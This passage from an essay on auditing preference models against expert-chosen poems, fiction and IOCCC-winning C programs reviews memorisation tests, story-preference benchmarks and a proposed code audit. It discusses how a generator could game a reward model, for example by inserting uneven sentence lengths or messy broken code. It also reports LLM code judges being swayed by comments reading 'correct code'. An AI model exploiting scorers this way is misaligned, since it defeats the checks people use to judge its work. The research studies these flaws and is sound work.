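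Expert selection may make a text more recognisable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) cites a study by D'Souza and Mimno, who found that inclusion in the 1983 *Norton Anthology of Literature* was the most likely factor in ChatGPT memorising a poem. The same paper reports that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41 percent of a sample of poems from the collections of two major poetry organisations. The works that experts pick for an audit are also the ones that other people copy, quote and discuss online.

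### Scoring works blind

An auditor can test for memorisation before scoring anything. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) hid a character's name in passages that contained no other names and asked models to supply it. Because the passage gives almost no clue, a correct answer suggests that the model remembers the book. One of the researchers tried the task and got none right, and always guessing "Mary" would be correct 0.6 percent of the time.

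GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98 percent of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Its average was 24.4 percent for novels published before 1923, but 2.6 percent for Pulitzer nominees and 2.0 percent for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Books can therefore be acclaimed without being heavily memorised, which gives an auditor plenty of admired books to choose from. But a low result doesn't prove that a model has never seen a book, and newer models may remember more.

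This test won't work for most of Queneau's exercises, because the people on the bus have no names. The auditor could instead give the model the first half of a passage and check whether it continues with the original words. Neither test works on most preference models, because they return only a score. The auditor can, however, test the language model that a preference model started from. If that model has memorized the passage, the preference model may have retained it.

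Works that fail these checks need replacing, and each kind of replacement has a drawback:

- Little-known works by accomplished writers, which Moëll recommends, are less likely to be memorised, but fewer experts have vouched for them.
- A new translation changes the wording, though a model could still recognise Queneau's story from the bus, the hat and the button. The score would also depend on the translator's skill.
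- Unpublished pieces offer the best protection. An auditor could borrow work that magazine editors have accepted but not yet printed, which would combine expert selection with text that no model has seen.

People who supply the comparison judgements should read blind too. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), participants rated short fragments of novels without knowing who wrote them. They often agreed on which phrases stood out but sometimes disagreed about whether those phrases were literary, so an auditor should collect enough ratings to measure disagreement as well as the average.

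### The prose that nobody has scored

Haverals and Martin left out the exercises that rearrange letters or words so thoroughly that readers can't follow the story. That was sensible for a study of labels, but those exercises are the most useful for an audit because they are the least like ordinary prose. If the pattern in the seven distorted styles extends to them, GPT-4's versions might have won even more often, unless GPT-4 had scrambled its own text just as thoroughly.

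The study also does not show how a trained preference model would behave. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences made the models favour human authors, but they did not compare models before and after such training. That comparison would be simple with open models. An auditor could also add the author labels to a preference model's prompt and measure how much the scores change.

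No published study appears to have scored James Joyce, Gertrude Stein or similar writers with a preference model. The nearest case is Moëll's test, in which a language model rather than a preference model judged Woolf. Research on Joyce has covered other topics. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests whether models have memorised books including *Ulysses*, and *Statistics of punctuation in experimental literature* (2024) measures how many words Joyce leaves between punctuation marks.

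The punctuation study could help an auditor choose passages. In roughly the second half of *Ulysses* and all of *Finnegans Wake*, the longer Joyce goes without a punctuation mark, the less likely one is to come next. His earlier books do not follow this pattern. An auditor could score passages from before and after the change to see whether a model's scores fall as the prose becomes less conventional. The author's reputation would be roughly constant, although a model might know some of the books better than others.

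## Preference models for fiction against readers and professional writers

Researchers have tested preference models far more on ordinary fiction than on writers like Joyce. Three recent benchmarks measure how often models choose the same texts as people. *Beyond Correctness* presents WritingPreferenceBench, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, and *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from Reddit votes. None relies on a canon or a list of prize winners, and each uses the judgments of a different group of people.

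| Benchmark | Texts compared | Source of the verdicts | Guessing | Standard preference models | Best ready-made judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | Two AI texts | Trained annotators | 50% | 52.7% on average | 68.7% (English only) |
| StoryRMB | Four stories, at most one by a person | Language models and students of English | 25% | 27.9% on average | 66.3% |
| LitBench | Two stories by Reddit users | Reddit voters | 50% | 78% after training on such votes | 73.1% |

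### Pairs without obvious mistakes

For WritingPreferenceBench, 20 language models responded to requests in 51 genres, from poems and science fiction to CVs and marketing emails. Software removed responses with serious errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fit for publication. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs of responses, two-thirds of them in English, in which at least two of three annotators favoured the same one.

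Four standard preference models picked that text 52.7 percent of the time. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that such models have mainly learned to detect errors, which gives them little basis for choosing between two texts without errors.

The four models differed in accuracy, however. RM-Mistral-7B was right on 62.6 percent of the English pairs, which can't be luck with 1,200 pairs. Nvidia built another of the models, AceMath, to grade mathematics, so its 46.8 percent in English is weak evidence about models trained on general preferences. The published English results for AceMath and a Skywork model are also identical in seven of eight genre groups, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Leaving out either set would raise the average to only 53.5 percent.

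The three models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict did better, averaging about 65 percent across both languages. The paper's headline figure for them, 81.8 percent, is one model's result on the English pairs. The other two scored 56.8 and 62.5 percent in English, no better than RM-Mistral. Fourteen general language models used as judges averaged 53.9 percent, and those that reasoned at length had no clear advantage.

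Poetry is the genre closest to the audit, but its results come from very few pairs. The published percentages are consistent with about 25 English pairs and 11 Chinese ones. AceMath's 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry would then be two correct out of 11.

Length may have helped the models identify the preferred texts, although the researchers tried to rule this out. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

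### Human stories against machine stories

Each of StoryRMB's 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, one of them marked as the best. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 items. In the other 509, one story came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, found the marked story most often, in 66.3 percent of items. Eight ready-made preference models averaged 27.9 percent, and the weakest scored 14.9 percent, well below chance. Models did much worse when a person had written the marked story, so Xia and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favour machine-written stories.

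Such a bias would distort any audit that compares human works with AI texts, but the annotators' verdicts are weak evidence for it. Xia and colleagues presumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm this. The annotators were unsure about 91 of 600 cases and apparently confirmed all the others. They never found an AI story better, which is surprising because readers often prefer AI texts in blind comparisons. If they knew which story they were supposed to confirm, this could have swayed them, as author labels swayed the people who judged Queneau's exercises. The human stories were also by forum users, not acclaimed writers.

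Four language models ranked the candidates in the items with only AI stories. In 394 of these items, the models' rankings agreed well enough that annotators checked the resulting ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. Annotators ranked the stories themselves in the other 230. StoryRMB therefore partly measures agreement with other language models. This could help explain why one automatic scoring method, which Xia and colleagues tested separately, found the marked story in 94 percent of the AI-only items but only 54 percent of those with a human story.

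### Stories ranked by Reddit voters

LitBench also uses the WritingPrompts forum. Fein and colleagues paired stories that users had posted under the same prompt, and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They kept only pairs in which that story was the newer one, so its lead couldn't be due to having had longer to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time.

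Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, agreeing with the voters on 73.1 percent of 2,480 test pairs. A standard preference model reached 78 percent after training on 43,827 other pairs from the forum, so preference models can evidently learn a taste in fiction if their training data contains it. Training models to write out their reasoning lowered accuracy to 72 percent, so the advantage of reasoning reported in *Beyond Correctness* may not hold generally.

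The preferences come from people who vote on a writing forum. An earlier version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. One experimental device, self-referential storytelling, such as a narrator who addresses the reader about the story, was among the features that best predicted a win. But when the researchers read 50 pairs of stories, they found some of the losing ones hard to finish because of confusing plots or strange diction, which many experimental works also have.

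The trained model did poorly on five other tests of writing quality, with accuracy between 47 and 54 percent on four and 67 percent on the fifth. Experts supplied many of the labels in those tests, but most of the texts were AI-generated, so the drop could come from the change in judges or in texts. Conversely, WQRM, which was trained largely on edits by expert writers, scored 24.0 percent on StoryRMB, about the same as guessing.

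Fein and colleagues also used their model to rank 64 new AI stories for each of 40 prompts. When 46 online workers compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories, they chose the top-ranked one 56.4 percent of the time. That is a small margin between the first and last of 64 stories, though AI stories written for the same prompt may not differ much.

### Famous poets against ChatGPT

The benchmarks don't compare lay and expert taste on the same texts, but other experiments provide evidence on each. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes and criticises a poetry experiment that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024. Porter and Machery took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and used the first five it produced.

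Some participants (1,634, according to Smithsonian magazine) tried to tell ChatGPT's poems from human ones and did slightly worse than chance. Others rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and tended to rate ChatGPT's higher. About 90 percent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. When explaining their guesses, participants complained that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about AI poems.

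Davis agrees with that explanation but considers the AI poems banal and the real ones far better. Nearly all the AI poems rhyme in one of two simple patterns, and a crude rule based on rhyme and stanza form would correctly identify about 88 percent of the experiment's poems as AI or human. Davis still accepts that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable.

Davis also points out that most of the chosen poets are difficult, and suggests that Tennyson or Robert Frost might have done better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lay readers dislike canonical poetry in general. One of the supposed AI poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a stanza by Emily Dickinson, but two poems out of 50 are unlikely to have changed the result.

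### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and lay readers directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US degree for creative writers. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

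In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage for its writing quality. The percentages for the prompted models were calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI preferred | Fine-tuned AI preferred | Agreement (kappa), prompted | Agreement (kappa), fine-tuned |
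|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Readers and trained writers had opposite preferences about the prompted models, but both favoured the fine-tuned one, so the writers weren't rejecting all machine-written text. They disliked passages that an AI detector could easily identify, and the detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Style features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16 percent of the link between detectability and the writers' dislike.

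*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that the writers and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. By majority vote, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of the pairs that included prompted AI output. The two papers appear to describe the same writing task and the same 28 writers, so this result is not independent confirmation.

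These experts were a narrow group, aged between 25 and 35, living in the United States and mostly trained in similar programmes. They were also judging one another's passages. Some of the gap between them and general readers may reflect what MFA programmes teach. The human passages were imitations of acclaimed authors, whose own text the researchers left out because readers might have recognised it.

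### When a low score is an accurate prediction

If lay readers prefer ChatGPT's imitation to a poem by Plath, a preference model that gives Plath the lower score predicts their choice correctly, even if every critic disagrees. But the size of the score gap can still be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference rate of p corresponds to a score lead of log(p / (1 − p)). General readers chose the prompted AI passages 57 percent of the time, so a model that matched them should put the AI passage about 0.3 points ahead on average. Trained writers chose the AI passages 27 percent of the time, so a model that matched them should put the AI passage about 1.0 points behind. If a model trained on lay choices put the AI passages four points ahead, it would correctly predict which text most lay readers prefer, but it would greatly exaggerate their dislike of the human text by predicting that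 98 percent of them prefer the AI passages.

An auditor could therefore compare the size of a model's score gaps with the split among readers, as well as checking whether the model and the readers favour the same work. Accuracy figures, like those from the three benchmarks, don't show this exaggeration because they depend only on which text scored higher.

### High scores for prose that only sounds literary

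A preference model could also make the opposite error and give high scores to text that has the surface features of literature but little else. Human readers do this too. Davis recalls an experiment, described by the critic I. A. Richards in 1929, in which students judged poems without knowing who wrote them. George Orwell wrote that they praised a poem by Alfred Noyes, which he considered "spurious bombast", and showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne.

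For preference models, some of the evidence comes from StoryReward, which Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Its better version found the marked story in 75.0 percent of StoryRMB's items, more than any ready-made model. But the stories it selected had more uneven sentence lengths than the marked stories did. The researchers measured this with a statistic called excess kurtosis:

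kurtosis = E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Here X is the length of a sentence, μ the average length, σ the standard deviation and E the average over all sentences. The result is high when a few sentences are much longer or shorter than the rest, which is common in human prose. Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward learned to treat this unevenness as a sign of quality. If so, a generator trained on StoryReward's scores could score higher by putting a two-word sentence among long ones, whether or not that suited the story.

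An earlier attempt did worse. The researchers trained a model to prefer original human stories to machine-written ones, and it scored below 30 percent on StoryRMB. They think it relied on superficial differences between human and machine language. But those differences must have been specific to the training data, because a model that always chose the human story when there was one would have been right on all 509 items that included one, or 45 percent of the benchmark.

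The prompted AI passages that general readers preferred are another likely source of this error. A model trained on those readers' choices would learn to score such prose above human writing, even though trained writers judged it worse. But imitation is not always inferior, since the same writers preferred the fine-tuned passages to their colleagues' work. An auditor needs evidence that good readers reject a text, not just that a machine wrote it, before calling its high score a mistake.

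None of this shows directly that preference models reward empty literary prose. An auditor could run a simple test by replacing some of the words in admired passages, so that the rhythm and vocabulary remain literary but the sense is lost, and scoring both versions under the same prompt. A model that gives both versions similar scores is responding to how literary the prose sounds.

### Does an average taste belong to anyone?

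All three benchmarks reduce many people's judgements to one verdict per item, and a standard preference model does the same with its training data. Guo and colleagues objected that the result is the taste of an imaginary typical person. Suppose, for example, that poetry readers fall into three equal groups. Each group loves a different kind of poem, dislikes what the other two love and finds a fourth kind, pleasant rhyming verse, acceptable. Against any of the other three kinds, the rhyming verse wins two-thirds of the votes. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore scores it 0.69 points above each of them, although it is nobody's favourite, and a generator trained hard on that score would write almost nothing but rhyming verse.

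Replacing lay raters with editors or prize juries would not remove the problem, because developers would still be averaging different tastes. On this view, a preference model needs information about the individual user, such as their past choices.

How much an average loses depends on how much people disagree. Suppose that a share p of readers prefers one text in a pair. Two randomly chosen readers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best single prediction is right for whichever share is larger. If A is the average rate of agreement over many pairs, a model that gives every reader the same scores can predict at most this share of individual choices:

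highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½√(2A − 1)

For the prompted AI passages, a kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed roughly 55 percent of the time, which limits accuracy to about 66 percent. The trained writers agreed roughly 77 percent of the time, which raises the limit to about 87 percent. Averaging the trained writers' preferences therefore loses much less than averaging the general readers' preferences. The writers may agree partly because they had similar training, and a more varied group of critics might agree less.

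There is also a good case for using an average as the default. A system has no past choices to learn from when a user is new. In the invented example, it would displease two-thirds of people with any of the three distinctive kinds of poem, but nobody with the rhyming verse. Even if a system could learn individual tastes, most people would probably still share some preferences, such as for coherent stories.

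Low agreement also doesn't prove that people have firm individual tastes. Some general readers may have chosen hastily or had no real preference between the passages, and averaging cancels out that noise. The people who rated paintings in LAPIS had very stable tastes for or against abstract art, but we can't tell from Chakrabarty and colleagues' figures whether readers of fiction do. To find out, researchers could have the same people judge many similar pairs and check whether those who prefer the more difficult passage in half of the pairs also prefer it in the rest.

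## Winners of the Obfuscated C Code Contest as a test for code scoring

Code has an advantage over fiction for this kind of audit because an auditor can rewrite a program in another style and run both versions to check that they do the same thing. Winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC) are a natural starting point, but no published study appears to have scored them with a preference model or a language-model judge. The audit below is therefore a proposal, with no results to report, though experiments on other code show some of the problems it would face.

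### The contest

Contestants in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC) submit working C programs whose purpose and method are hard to tell from the code. The contest began in 1984, and its founder, Landon Curt Noll, is still a judge. The IOCCC's *Suggestions for visitors* lists seven goals, including writing the most obscure program within the rules, having fun, and showing the value of clear code through negative examples.

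In IOCCC's *29th International Obfuscated C Code Contest Official Guidelines* (2025), the judges describe how they examine a submission. They read the source code, expand the abbreviations the author has defined, and run the text through a "beautifier", which restores a conventional layout. A program that is hard to read only because of its layout is much less obscure after this step. The judges also study the algorithm, compile the program (translate it into a form a computer can run) and execute it.

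The judges do not know who wrote a submission unless it wins. The IOCCC holds more than three rounds of judging but keeps the exact number secret, along with the number of submissions (IOCCC, 2026).

After a four-year break, the judges announced 23 winners on 2 August 2025. The previous record was 15, according to IOCCC's *Twenty Eighth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* (2025). One winning program runs a language model with 7 billion parameters, and another prints a salmon recipe from code written in invisible characters. The judges announced 22 more winners on 6 June 2026, including an emulator of the Game Boy console and a program that turns its own source code into a game of Pong.

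The entry names suggest that these 45 programs came from about 27 authors or teams across the two years. IOCCC's *Twenty Ninth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* shows that three people won three prizes each in 2026. An auditor who treated every program as independent would overstate how certain the results were.

### A winning program in one line

The best one-liner of 2025, by Stephen Dolan, is 135 characters long. It turns ten hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) into an 80-by-80-pixel picture. For example, faf6bdafe6 produces a calendar icon, and f843928fe0 produces a mail icon.

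Dolan also wanted the program to have its own icon, a computer screen showing the letter C, but the line had no room left to store it. The icon is instead in the MD5 hash of the program's source code, a string of digits that standard software computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash unpredictably. When a user feeds the program this hash, it draws the icon.

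The practical way to get such a hash is to keep changing the program slightly until its hash has the right digits. Ten hexadecimal digits have 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, values, so a search for one exact icon would take about a trillion attempts on average. Dolan hints at the many attempts in his notes on the program, where he writes, "Several variants of this program were considered. Several."

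The judges present the source of the icon as a riddle, because the program's text contains no mysterious numbers that could encode the picture and the input digits control the pixels in a regular way. The line also contains odd symbols such as "?!" and "^-", which Dolan calls the interrobang and the wink. Each is just two ordinary C operators side by side.

An ordinary code reviewer would notice few of these merits, but would see a dense line that needs special compiler settings and still triggers warnings.

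### Being unreadable is not enough

The judges mark down many programs that are very hard to read. A common way to make a program hard to follow is to fill it with goto, an instruction that makes the computer jump to another place in the code. According to the 2025 guidelines, this trick is old and unlikely to get a program through the final rounds. Programs that use elaborate code to print something simple are "boring".

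The judges also value originality. In their remarks on the losing 2025 submissions, they write that a program whose obfuscation strongly resembles a past winner's is unlikely to reach the final rounds. Even skilfully shrinking an existing program to fit the size limit may not be enough.

The judges tend to prefer a conventionally laid out program to the same program written as a dense block of code. They suggest that a clean-looking program with misleading comments and variable names could be a very good start. In the guidelines for the 28th contest, they explain that extreme obfuscation is sometimes easier to undo than the subtle kind (IOCCC, 2025). Software can restore a layout automatically, but it can't so easily correct a reader's false idea of what a program does.

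A scoring model that sees only the source code has less information than the judges, who also watched the program run and read the author's remarks. The judges admit that humour in those remarks improves a contestant's chances. A model can't tell whether a trick is new unless it has learned about earlier winners. Auditors should prefer recent winners, because a trick that won in the 1980s might lose today.

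Losing submissions would make a good comparison set, but the contest does not publish them, since publication is the prize. Entrants may publish their own, and more than one of the 2026 winners was an improved version of a program that had lost before. An auditor could ask those entrants for both versions. Each pair would have the same author and basic idea but different results, though the earlier version might have lost only because the competition was stronger that year.

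### What language models have done with these programs

In The New Stack's *The ‘Obfuscated C Code Contest’ Confronts the Age of AI* (2025), the judge Leonid Broukhis describes mixed results when the judges tried language models on contest entries. The models could guess what some programs did from their overall structure, but a model was "completely clueless" about others. Noll added that the judges had not used language models to choose the winners. This informal trial tested explanation rather than scoring, and current models may do much better.

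Two earlier papers also tested whether models understand such code. In one of them, *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023), GPT-4 recognised 22 code samples as contest entries, while GPT-3.5 recognised two. Neither model was good at producing a working, readable version of obfuscated code. The winners are all in a public repository, so an auditor should check whether the model being tested recognises them, as with Queneau's exercises.

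*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to the design needed here. It used ten tasks, such as computing π and playing tic-tac-toe, each with a contest winner and a plain C program, and measured how many inputs a reconstructed version of each program handled correctly. This shows how well a language model can convey what a program does. It doesn't show which program the model would score higher, but an auditor could reuse the ten pairs.

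### When a low score is correct

The contest's organisers present the winners partly as examples of how not to program, whereas museum curators do not exhibit Cubist portraits as examples of bad painting. One of the organisers' stated goals is to provide "a safe forum for poor C code". If a developer asks for clear code, a low score from a preference model for Dolan's line is consistent with the judges' view of it.

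A low score would also be reasonable if the request didn't mention style. Someone who asks for a program that draws icons probably wants to be able to maintain it. The prize is awarded for qualities that person didn't ask for, so winning it doesn't show that the low score is wrong.

The informative test is to ask for an obfuscated program, so that only the contest winner meets the request, however good the plain program is. If the model still scores the plain program higher, it has failed to account for the request, much as HPSv3 did when it scored crisp pictures higher under captions that asked for blur.

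The user's request should ask for a working program that is obfuscated in an ingenious and original way. If it asks only for code that is hard to read, a program scrambled by software is a legitimate answer, and scoring it above the winner would not be a mistake.

### Four versions of one program

To find out why a winner scores low, an auditor could prepare four versions of it:

- **Winner:** the prize-winning code, along with the compiler settings it needs.
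- **Plain:** a rewrite that does the same thing with meaningful names, a conventional layout and a simple method.
- **Scrambled:** the plain version after software has replaced its names with random letters, removed its layout and added gotos. It works, but there is no clever idea in it.
- **Broken:** the winner with one or two characters changed, so that it still compiles but gives wrong results.

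Dolan's program is an awkward choice because its best trick depends on its exact text. Any rewrite has a different hash and would no longer draw its own icon. The Pong program has the same problem, as do winners whose source code is laid out as a picture.

The best one-liner of 2026, by Volker Diels-Grabsch, would be easier to use. It compresses files and shrank one example from 2,638 bytes to 1,999. An auditor can test any version of it by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

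The auditor would score all four versions under both requests. The prompt offset cancels in the gap between two versions scored under the same request, so the auditor should compare gaps rather than single scores. The effect of the request is the change in the gap between the winner and the plain version:

effect = [r(obfuscated, winner) − r(obfuscated, plain)] − [r(clear, winner) − r(clear, plain)]

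Here r(obfuscated, winner) is the winner's score under the request for obfuscated code, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A large positive effect means the model responds to the request, and an effect near zero means it doesn't.

### What the patterns would mean

The scores in this table are invented. They show how four different models might score the same four versions.

| Invented model | Request | Winner | Plain | Scrambled | Broken |
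|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the request | Clear | 1 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Obeys the request | Obfuscated | 6 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Fixed taste | Clear | 1 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Fixed taste | Obfuscated | 2 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| Obeys but can't read | Clear | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys but can't read | Obfuscated | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed taste and can't read | Clear | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed taste and can't read | Obfuscated | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

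When the request is for clear code, all four models score the winner 1 and the plain version 6. An audit that used only that request would find no difference between the models.

The model that follows the request reverses this order when the user asks for obfuscated code, which gives an effect of 10 points. It also ranks the winner above the scrambled version, as the contest's judges probably would, and ranks the broken version last.

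For the model with a fixed taste, every score rises by one point under the second request, so the gaps stay the same and the effect is zero. The model scores the winner three points above the broken version, so it evidently can parse the winner to some extent, but it scores the plain program higher than the winner. A generator trained on these scores would tend to write tidy code for a user who had asked for a puzzle. Safety training could also produce this pattern, since people who write malicious software also obfuscate it.

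The model that follows the instruction but can't interpret the code scores the winner, the scrambled version and the broken version equally, even though its effect of 9 points looks almost as good as 10. It has learned that obfuscated code looks messy, so a generator trained on it could get high scores for messy code that doesn't work.

The model in the last two rows, like the model with a fixed taste, scores the winner five points below the plain version under both requests. Only its scores for the scrambled and broken versions show that it can't distinguish a brilliant program from a faulty one.

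The winner and its broken version might also score equally because the model detects the fault but gives it little weight. To check, the auditor could introduce a similar fault into the plain version. If this lowers the plain version's score, but the original fault didn't lower the winner's, the model probably can't read the winner's code.

A model that has memorised the winner might also score the broken version lower simply because any altered copy is less familiar. A harmless change, such as renaming a variable, would test for this. If it lowers the score as much as the fault does, the gap between the winner and the broken version is not evidence that the model understood the code.

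People may also struggle with the broken version. Gizmodo's *The World’s Weirdest Coding Contest Honors the Most Unreadable Programs* describes how the security researcher LaurieWired tried to predict what earlier winning programs did, using code that software had partly reconstructed from the compiled versions. About half of the predictions were right. Raters who compare answers quickly would presumably do worse, so a preference model could not learn much from their choices about which obfuscated programs work.

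### How surface features sway code judges

In the invented table, a version's score depends only on its clarity, ingenuity and correctness. Real scores would probably also depend on unrelated details. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with six language models as judges. They took 200 beginner-level problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each, and asked the judges whether each solution was correct. Then they made changes that did not affect what the programs did, and asked again.

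The table shows how often one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted Python programs as correct. The figures for incorrect programs follow from its published accuracy.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| Eight unused functions added | 89.3% | 53.4% |
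| Comment suggesting an inexpert author | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 68.8% | 23.5% |

Random names made the judge more likely to accept a program, although they would make the code harder for most people to read. Longer names had a larger effect, and single-letter names made acceptance slightly less likely. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Adding eight raised the acceptance rate, but it also made the code more than five times as long on average, so length alone might explain the increase.

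Such changes affected all six judges, some far more than Gemini. A comment reading "correct code" raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49.0 to 83.3 percent, and of incorrect ones from 16.5 to 41.9 percent.

These results suggest that the scrambled version could score higher because of its names alone if the scrambling software uses long random names and the winner uses single letters. The auditor should give both versions names of similar length. Program length is harder to match, because a plain rewrite of a one-line program will nearly always be longer. Adding unused code to the winner would show how much length affects the score, but it would also spoil a program that the judges admired for being short.

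Misleading comments are another confound. When Moon and colleagues added comments describing the wrong task, the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 86.5 to 59.8 percent. The contest's judges recommend misleading comments as a form of obfuscation, so the same comment could help a program win the prize and lower its score from a preference model. An auditor could score such a winner with and without its comments.

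The study can't show how large these effects would be in the proposed audit, and preference models might respond differently. Its judges assessed correctness rather than preference, the five languages did not include C, and all six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### How far running the code helps

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging, apparently without running the programs on them. This made its accuracy somewhat less sensitive to the six kinds of change. Their average effect fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points for incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct ones. Writing tests also lowered Gemini's average accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6 to 66.8 percent.

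Running the programs is much more reliable, because comments and variable names don't affect how a program runs. The auditor could run every version on the same inputs and include the results in the prompt. If a model still scored the winner below the scrambled version when the prompt showed that both had passed every test, the lower score would be unlikely to come from doubt about whether the winner works.

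However, contest programs are unusually hard to test. Some produce sound or games instead of text. One 2025 winner by Yusuke Endoh takes about 23.5 hours to draw a 512 by 512 pixel image. The guidelines also allow a program to do something dull when software builds it automatically and something cleverer when a person is involved, so an automatic test could miss the clever part.

A bug in the testing software can also lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a prize-winning program is broken. Diels-Grabsch warns that a widely used decompression program has a bug that makes it unsuitable for checking the one-liner's output. The organisers advise people not to install winning programs, so the auditor should run them on an isolated machine.

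Tests can't show that the winner is more ingenious than the scrambled version, since both work. The contest's guidelines suggest that its judges would prefer the winner, but the judges never saw the scrambled version. So the auditor should show both to experienced C programmers, without mentioning the prize, and ask which better answers the request for ingenious obfuscation. The programmers would need time to study the code and run it, as the contest's judges did.

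## Does selection by experts establish value?

An audit of contest-winning programs, like an audit of museum paintings or prize-winning books, treats the experts' choice as a sign that the works are good. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Experts chose these works for their merit.
2. Their choice is good evidence that the works have value.
3. A model that gives valuable works low scores has missed that value.

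Experts sometimes choose works for reasons other than merit, and their idea of merit may depend more on habit or social class than on the works. In addition, developers build preference models to predict what people like, which may not be the same as value.

### Why works enter a collection

Museums keep many objects that no curator considers beautiful. A broken pot can help date the site where archaeologists found it, and a clumsy portrait may be the only record of what someone looked like. Rarity and good documentation also count in an object's favour. LAION's predictor gave most of the Met's Greek and Roman objects low scores, but those scores don't necessarily conflict with the museum's decision to keep the objects.

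Some works enter museums because of who owned them. The painter Gustave Caillebotte, who had inherited a fortune, bought his Impressionist friends' pictures when few other people would, and left them to the French state when he died in 1894. Many now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. According to Cutting (2003), a psychologist who studied the collection, Caillebotte bought three Manets in 1884 to support Manet's widow.

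The philosopher George Dickie separated the question of what is art from the question of what is good. In *Art and the Aesthetic* (1974), he argued that an object becomes art when someone acting on behalf of the art world, who may be the artist alone, puts it forward as a candidate for appreciation. A candidate can fail, so a work can be art and still be bad. On this theory, a urinal in a gallery can be art because of its status as a candidate, whether or not it is any good.

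Museums turn down most of the art they could acquire, so their choices must carry some information as well as confer status. The auditor has to find out what that information is. Acquisition records and jury citations often include the reasons for a choice, so the auditor could use them to keep only the works that experts chose for artistic merit.

### How much a choice proves

Even when experts choose for merit, the strength of the evidence depends on how selective they are and how rare good work is. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

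odds that a chosen work is good = odds before the choice × P(chosen if good) / P(chosen if not good)

Suppose that one novel in 20 is good, and that a jury is ten times as likely to choose a good novel as an ordinary one. Winning then raises a novel's odds of being good from 1:19 to 10:19, or a 34 percent chance. Most winners would be ordinary, but the audit could still work because it compares groups, and good novels would be about seven times as common among winners as among all novels.

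If a second, equally skilled jury independently chose the same novel, the chance would rise to 84 percent, but it would stay at 34 percent if that jury simply followed the first. An auditor should therefore prefer works that several groups have admired independently, though critics, curators and juries usually know what others have praised.

The same rule helps show the effect of demographic skews. Most Pulitzer winners have been white and male, as Gururangan and colleagues noted. Suppose a jury overlooks four out of five books by women, good and ordinary alike. The ratio in the formula is still ten, so a woman's winning book is as likely to be good as a man's. But a woman's losing book is more likely to be good than a man's, because the jury overlooked so many good books by women. This kind of skew therefore harms a comparison set of losing books more than the set of winners. If juries also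 favor weak books by well-connected men, the winners become less reliable too.

### Hume's good critics

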